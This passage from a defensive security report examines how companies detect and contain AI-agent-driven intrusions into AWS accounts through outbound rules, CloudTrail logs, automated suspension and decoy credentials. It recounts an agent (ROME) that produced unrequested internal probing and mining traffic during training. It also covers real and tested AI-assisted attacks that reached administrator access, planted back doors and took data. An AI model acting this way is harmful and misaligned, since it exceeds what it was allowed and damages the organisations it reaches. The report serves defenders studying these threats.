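Other exceptions are needed for roles that services use to act on their own behalf, and for partners that need access from their own networks. AWS's own tools can also need exceptions. According to AWS, Systems Manager reads some files from a bucket that AWS owns, so a rule that limits a company's identities to the company's own resources has to allow access to that bucket.

*Data Perimeters* (2026), a practitioners' talk at the June fwd:cloudsec conference, calls a perimeter at scale "absolutely doable", though it requires combining several policy types, making exceptions and avoiding disruption to customers. Large companies with a dedicated team may well manage it, but judging by the adoption figures, few seem to have done so across the whole organisation.

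### Outbound rules and permitted services

Unlike network conditions, outbound rules apply to traffic that involves no cloud credential. An agent that has taken over a machine may try to download tools, contact an outside host or send stolen data away. A rule that permits only a short list of destinations can block all of these.

The weak points are the permitted destinations. Any shared service that fetches things from outside the network could become a relay, as OpenAI's package service did. A company should therefore assume that every machine that can use such a service can reach whatever the service can reach.

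Cloud storage creates a similar problem because every customer's buckets belong to the same service. A rule that lets a machine contact the service may also let it write to a bucket the attacker owns. Tafani-Dereeper recommends policies on private endpoints that let machines write only to buckets in their own account, whatever permissions the machines have. The company also has to block the ordinary internet route to the storage service, or the machine can bypass the endpoint.

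An outbound control can also reveal an agent that nobody suspected. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes training an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured outbound rule or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared alert times with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. None of the agent's tasks included instructions to generate this traffic.

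The firewall's alerts only pointed to the servers, so the team needed its own records to identify the agent as the cause. The paper describes the traffic as flagged but doesn't mention the firewall blocking it, so the episode supports outbound monitoring as a detective control but is little evidence about prevention. The paper doesn't include the number of alerts, and we can't know how much similar traffic the firewall missed.

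### When the agent is already inside

Network conditions are weakest when an agent works from a permitted location. At Hugging Face, the stolen VPN key let outside computers join the internal network and pass checks that depended on being inside it. AISI's agent began on a developer's virtual machine, so a check on the source network would presumably have accepted its requests. When an attacker directs an AgentCore agent through its chat window, the requests also come from the agent's usual environment.

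Attackers may often start with access to one of the victim's own machines. Datadog quotes a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. Many such vulnerabilities let the attacker run code on one of the victim's machines, where a network condition doesn't limit what that machine's role can do. AWS cautions that a data perimeter doesn't replace fine-grained permissions.

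A company can still make this position less useful by binding credentials to individual machines, so that a compromised server can't use another server's credentials, and by requiring a separate check before a new device joins the internal network. The company can also install sensors on the machines it controls to monitor an agent confined to them. If the agent used a rented host elsewhere, only the provider's log of its requests would show what it was doing.

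## Does audit logging help when an intrusion takes minutes?

On AWS, a service called CloudTrail logs requests. A company can use the log to stop an intruder before they reach their goal, to limit the damage once they have reached it, or to reconstruct what happened. To stop a fast intrusion, the company must receive the record within minutes and respond immediately. It can still reconstruct the intrusion weeks later if the record is complete and unaltered.

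### What CloudTrail records

CloudTrail is on by default in every AWS account and keeps 90 days of *management events*, which are requests to view or change the account's configuration, such as listing users, assuming a role or rewriting a policy. It also records refused requests, so an attacker that learns by trial and error leaves a record of its failed attempts.

*Data events* are requests that use what the account contains, such as reading a stored file or running a small on-demand program. CloudTrail doesn't record them unless the customer turns them on and pays for them, because a busy bucket can receive millions of reads a day. With the default settings, a company can see that an intruder opened a bucket to outsiders, but not which files anyone read.

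CloudTrail doesn't record some activity. An intruder who logs in to a rented machine, or queries a database using the database's own password, sends no request to AWS, so the company needs separate logs of these logins and queries.

To keep events for longer than 90 days or feed them to alerting software, a customer creates a *trail*, which copies them to a storage bucket. The copies arrive about five minutes after the request on average, and AWS doesn't guarantee that time. Researchers have also occasionally found and reported AWS interfaces that carried out requests without recording them, and AWS has then fixed gaps of this kind.

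An intruder who gains administrator access to an account can normally switch off the account's trail or delete the log copies in its buckets. It is safer to use a trail for the whole organisation that stores its copies in a separate account, together with the SCPs against log tampering described earlier.

CloudTrail can also reveal whether somebody has altered the stored copies, if the customer turns this on. Once an hour it calculates a *hash* of each new log file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and puts the hashes in a signed digest:

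**Digestₖ = sign[ hash(file 1), …, hash(file n), hash(digestₖ₋₁) ]**

Each digest includes the hash of the previous one, so an intruder who edits or deletes an old file would have to forge AWS's signature to hide the change. The digests expose tampering but can't restore a deleted file.

### An administrator in eight minutes

On 28 November 2025, an attacker gained administrator access to a company's AWS account eight minutes after taking a set of its keys from public storage buckets. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from CloudTrail logs in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. Both worked for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

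| Hours and minutes since the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The attacker takes a user's access keys from the public buckets |
| 0:06 | The attacker fails to take on two administrator roles but gets three other roles |
| 0:08 | The attacker rewrites an on-demand program and uses it to obtain an administrator's keys |
| 0:11 | The attacker creates a new administrator |
| 0:58 | The attacker starts using the company's AI models |
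| 1:42 | The attacker starts an expensive machine suited to training AI models |
| 1:51 | The attacker loses access |

The keys belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate AI tasks. This user could read much of the account and change the code of on-demand programs, one of which ran with an administrator's role. This path to administrator rights was similar to the junior developer's in the earlier example, but shorter. The attacker changed the program three times, first targeting a user that had no administrator rights despite its name.

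Brucato and Clark count 19 AWS identities in the attack by adding five users to 14 separate sessions of six roles. Counting each role once, as this report does, gives 11. Four of the five users already existed, and the attacker gave them new keys. By either count, a defender who shut off only the original user would have left the attacker with many others.

Before using the company's AI models, the attacker checked whether the account was logging prompts and answers. It wasn't, and the attacker then made 13 requests to nine models. CloudTrail, which is a separate log, still recorded the requests, so Brucato and Clark could count them, but its entries don't show what the attacker asked.

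The audit log recorded the decisive steps of this attack and remained available afterwards. The attacker had administrator rights for an hour and 43 minutes, but Brucato and Clark mention no attempt to switch CloudTrail off. The attacker also copied log entries and read the findings of AWS's access analyser. An intruder can use those findings to decide where to go next, so a company should restrict who can read them.

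### Twenty-one minutes against eight

Suppose a log entry takes five minutes to arrive, a rule takes one minute to flag it, and a person takes 15 minutes to read the alert, judge it serious and cut off the credential. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for a weekend. The credential is then cut off 21 minutes after the suspicious request. Even if the first request with the stolen keys had set off the alert, the attacker would by then have been an administrator for 13 minutes.

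More generally, a response comes in time only if:

**s + d + r + a < g**

Here, s is when the request that triggers the rule is made, d is the delivery delay, r is the time the rule takes, a is the time until somebody or something acts, and g is when the attacker reaches the goal. In November, g was eight minutes. The table shows how early the warning sign would have had to come.

| Response | Total delay | When the warning sign had to come |
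|---|---|---|
| A person suspends the credential | 21 minutes | No time would have been early enough |
| Software suspends it immediately | 6 minutes | In the first two minutes |
| Software suspends it, and entries arrive in one minute | 2 minutes | In the first six minutes |

Automatic suspension therefore makes a timely response possible, but still difficult. The failed attempts to take on administrator roles came at 0:06. Software that reacted to them after the usual delivery delay would have acted at 0:12, a minute after the attacker created the new administrator. By then it would have had to suspend every identity the attacker had taken on or created, which requires tracing them from the first credential.

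The software can block a role's stolen temporary credentials only by removing the role's permissions or denying its existing sessions, and either step may interrupt legitimate programs that use the same role.

An attack Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026 left even less time. The attacker broke into a web-based tool for writing and running code and collected two cloud credentials from its server. About an hour later, the attacker used them to fetch a login key from AWS's secrets store, logged in to a gateway server with that key and copied an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, reports that the whole attack took under an hour, although the timestamps span 69 minutes.

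The intrusion took five minutes and 52 seconds from the first AWS request to the last database query. With a six-minute delay, software reacting to the first request would have acted eight seconds after the last query. CloudTrail would not have shown the data being copied, because the attacker queried the database directly.

But the attacker had started collecting credentials on the first server 62 minutes before using them on AWS. A sensor on that server could have given a person enough time to replace the credentials. In this attack, an alert from the server would have helped more than a faster rule on the cloud log, because it would have come earlier.

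### How much damage comes later

Attackers usually become administrators in order to do something else. In November, the attacker waited 47 minutes after creating the new administrator before using the company's AI models. A person who responded 21 minutes after the failed role attempts would have stepped in at 0:27, 31 minutes before the attacker first used a model and 75 minutes before the expensive machine started.

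Whoever ended the attack at 1:51 was too late to prevent either, but still limited the damage. The attacker had prepared a back door that would issue new credentials on request, but had not yet installed it. At $32.77 an hour, the machine cost less than three dollars for the five minutes it ran, and would have cost about $23,600 over a month. Brucato and Clark don't say who cut the attacker off or which alert, if any, prompted it.

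Other attackers who used AI stayed much longer. In July 2026 the incident response company Sygnia described a lone attacker who took 72 hours to compromise a company's AWS environment for extortion. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attacker first obtained an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. The attacker then used AI-assisted workflows to simultaneously find more secrets, create back doors, copy databases, and disrupt services to show the victim what the attacker could do. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the extortion succeeded.

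Sygnia estimates that the same attack would otherwise have taken weeks, but three days is still more than 200 times as long as the 21-minute response. Muncaster reports that the attacker benefited from gaps in the company's visibility and monitoring, so faster log delivery alone would probably not have helped the company much.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human attackers about two weeks. The agents set up overlapping ways back in, using login keys, cloud identities and the software pipeline. If the defenders had closed these one at a time, the agents could have used the rest to reopen them. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to automate containment so that it revokes credentials, ends sessions, freezes pipelines and isolates accounts at the same time.

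Unit 42 sells help with this, but its advice follows from what the agents did. A preventive control also stopped part of the attack. The agents tried to plant back doors in the files that define the company's cloud set-up, but rules protecting the main version of those files blocked them. The agents had ten hours and could re-plan after each failure, and they still didn't get past those rules.

*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who wanted money and used a team of agents. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* follows an AI-run intrusion through eight AWS identities and four accounts over 16 days. Evidently, an intrusion can last for days even when each step is fast, and in those cases an alert that comes 21 minutes late is still useful.

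### The traces of a search

An agent that tests everything it can reach produces many log entries. In the CyberStrikeAI case, 56 requests reached AWS within 141 milliseconds. No person works that fast, although deployment software and security scanners do.

Refused requests are more informative than speed alone. Unit 42 suggests looking for rapid switching between refused and accepted requests, several sign-ins at the same time, and AI model use by identities that had never used one before. In one of AWS's training scenarios for investigators, the first alerts are for failed operations on identities in one region and unusual AI model requests in another.

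The attacker in November left an odd trace by trying to take on the same administrative role in one account after another, including three that didn't belong to the organisation. A rule could catch this with very few false alarms, because legitimate software has little reason to guess account numbers.

The rules should count requests by credential as well as by network address. In the May case, 12 requests for secrets came from 11 addresses within 22 seconds. A rule that counted only by address would have registered one or two ordinary requests from each. Counting by access key or identity makes the burst more visible.

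Preventive controls can also warn of an intrusion. When an SCP blocks an account from leaving the organisation, the refusal is a strong warning. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to try, so a single attempt justifies waking someone up. A refused request to read a file is much weaker evidence, since employees and badly configured programs cause such refusals every day.

Some of these traces will probably become less common. Brucato and Clark expect agents to invent fewer account numbers as models improve. Clark argues that rules that match a known sequence of commands will quickly become less useful, because an agent composes a new sequence for each target. Rules that detect the attacker's goal, such as reading credentials or becoming an administrator, should stay useful longer. An agent might also spread out its requests, but that would give defenders more time.

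### What a wrong suspension costs

Software that suspends credentials will sometimes suspend the wrong ones. Suppose a company has 2,000 identities active each day, and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. That makes two wrong suspensions a day, or 730 a year. If the company suffers one real intrusion in that year and the rule catches it, then:

**Share of suspensions that are justified = 1 / (1 + 730) ≈ 0.14%**

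The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Intrusions are so much rarer than legitimate work that even a rule with a low error rate is wrong most of the times it fires. Wrongly suspending an employee's identity may lose them an hour's work, but suspending the role that runs an online shop stops the shop from taking orders. An intruder who knew about the rule could trigger it deliberately to cause an outage.

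A company can reduce the disruption from false alarms by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. On a weak signal, software could temporarily block an identity from changing anyone's access but let it continue its normal work. The block would also have to cover changes to programs, because the attacker in November became an administrator by rewriting one. The company would fully suspend an identity only on signals that almost never have an innocent cause.

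### Decoy credentials

A decoy is designed to give that kind of signal. It is a key, password or other item that looks valuable but protects nothing, and no legitimate program uses it. Access to it comes from an intruder, a curious employee or a tool that reads everything, and the company can list its own tools in advance.

An agent that tries everything should be likely to touch a decoy, as with Google's decoy perimeter. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, tested this with ten AI models in 951 attacks on an AWS environment. The models that gained administrator access took 14 minutes on average. According to Tracebit, 95.9% of the agents that gained this access touched a decoy before their first critical action, and the median first touch came in under two minutes.

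The median warning came eight minutes before that first critical action. That is too short for the person in the earlier calculation, who needs 15 minutes after the alert arrives, but it may be long enough for software. If the eight minutes start when the intruder touches the decoy, six minutes of delivery and processing would leave two minutes to respond in the median case and none in many runs. A company that relies on decoys therefore also needs a fast way to deliver and process their alerts.

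In the same tests, warning an agent that decoys might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. Tracebit interprets this to mean that merely suspecting decoys hampers an attacker. That seems right for the models it tested, but the warning might have less effect on a model that was better at distinguishing decoys from real targets.

An alert doesn't stop an attacker unless something acts on it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 attacks by seven models. Each attack started with a low-privilege identity and had a two-hour limit. In the baseline runs, with ordinary decoys in place and nobody responding, 70 of 71 attacks reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges. Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap meant to mislead the agents, including false documents, dead ends and slow services.

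| Models | Attacks that succeeded with ordinary decoys | Attacks that succeeded with all nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Astra, Opus and GLM | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

The overall success rate fell from 99% to 19%. One trap alone, a false report that labelled real targets as decoys, caused much of this drop. With that trap, the four models in the first row succeeded in 2 of 40 runs.

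The models behind this average differed widely. With all the traps in place, OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs, while Opus succeeded in three and GLM in two. With only ten runs, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere between about 44% and 97%, but Tracebit also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. The traps still slowed Astra from an average of 9 minutes to 81, which would give a person ample time to respond.

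Tracebit built the test environment and the traps, and chose the scoring method. It excluded runs in which a model refused the task or a provider blocked it, which is fair because those runs don't test decoys. Some trials were also unrealistic. Tracebit admits that some agents noticed the AWS environment was fake, and that others found footholds left over from earlier runs. It now starts every run from a blank copy. Tracebit also warns that AI can help attackers recognise old decoys that don't fit their surroundings, so companies need to keep their decoys up to date.

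There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In December 2026, AWS described an intruder, probably an AI agent, that found one of its decoy servers. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the intruder tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It tried five ways of taking the fake data, switching to another whenever one failed. The intruder did not hesitate to use the decoys, but this is a single case, and the server held nothing real that it could have chosen instead.

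### Reconstructing the attack

An intrusion's speed matters least when a company uses its logs afterward to find out what the intruder did. AWS says CloudTrail holds the evidence investigators need, but that they have to know which fields matter to see the full scope of an incident. Brucato and Clark's timeline shows that investigators can recover the order of events, the roles the attacker tried and the users the attacker created. If the company trusts that record, it can replace the affected credentials without rebuilding everything. If it never switched on data event logging, it may still have to assume that the intruder read every file they could open.

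It is harder to tell from a log whether the intruder was an AI. For the November attack, Brucato and Clark point to several clues. The attacker very quickly wrote code with thorough comments and error handling. One of the attacker's scripts referred to a code repository that doesn't exist, two of the wrong account numbers were simple runs of digits, and one role session had "claude" in its name.

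The invented repository is good evidence that a language model wrote the script. The account numbers are weaker evidence, because one of them appears as an example in AWS's documentation and a person could have copied it. Together, the clues support the claim that the attacker had help from AI, but they don't show that an AI chose the targets or ran the attack alone.

Clark goes further with the May case and calls it the first intrusion run by an AI agent that Sysdig's researchers had captured. The claim covers what happened after the break-in, and four observations support it:

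- The attacker requested particular database tables, including one that the apparent type of application doesn't have, with no sign on the server of what the database was for.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands divided and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it.
- The attacker took passwords and names from the output of one command and used them in the next.

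A prepared script could account for the third and perhaps the fourth. A person could have written the note. A script is a harder explanation for the guess about the tables, because someone who had prepared one for this database would have known what was in it. Clark's conclusion is probably right, but it relies on interpreting style and habits, and a person working with an AI assistant might leave much the same record.

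The evidence of AI use is weaker in the Sygnia case. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the company's findings, lists scripts, structured reports and extensive parallel activity. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* describes the use of AI as apparent and purported, and the evidence supports little more than that. AWS had only "moderate confidence" that the visitor to its decoy server was an agent, and acknowledged that a carefully written script could have been as fast.

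Unit 42 had a more direct source, the attacker, who said during ransom negotiations that they had used frontier models and agents. The attacker had reasons to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found files that the agents had used to pass information to one another.

Little of this evidence would appear in CloudTrail, which records requests. Investigators found the most telling clues in scripts, notes and commands on machines or in storage. A company that wants to learn whether the intruder was an agent, and how that agent chose its next step, has to keep those records as well.
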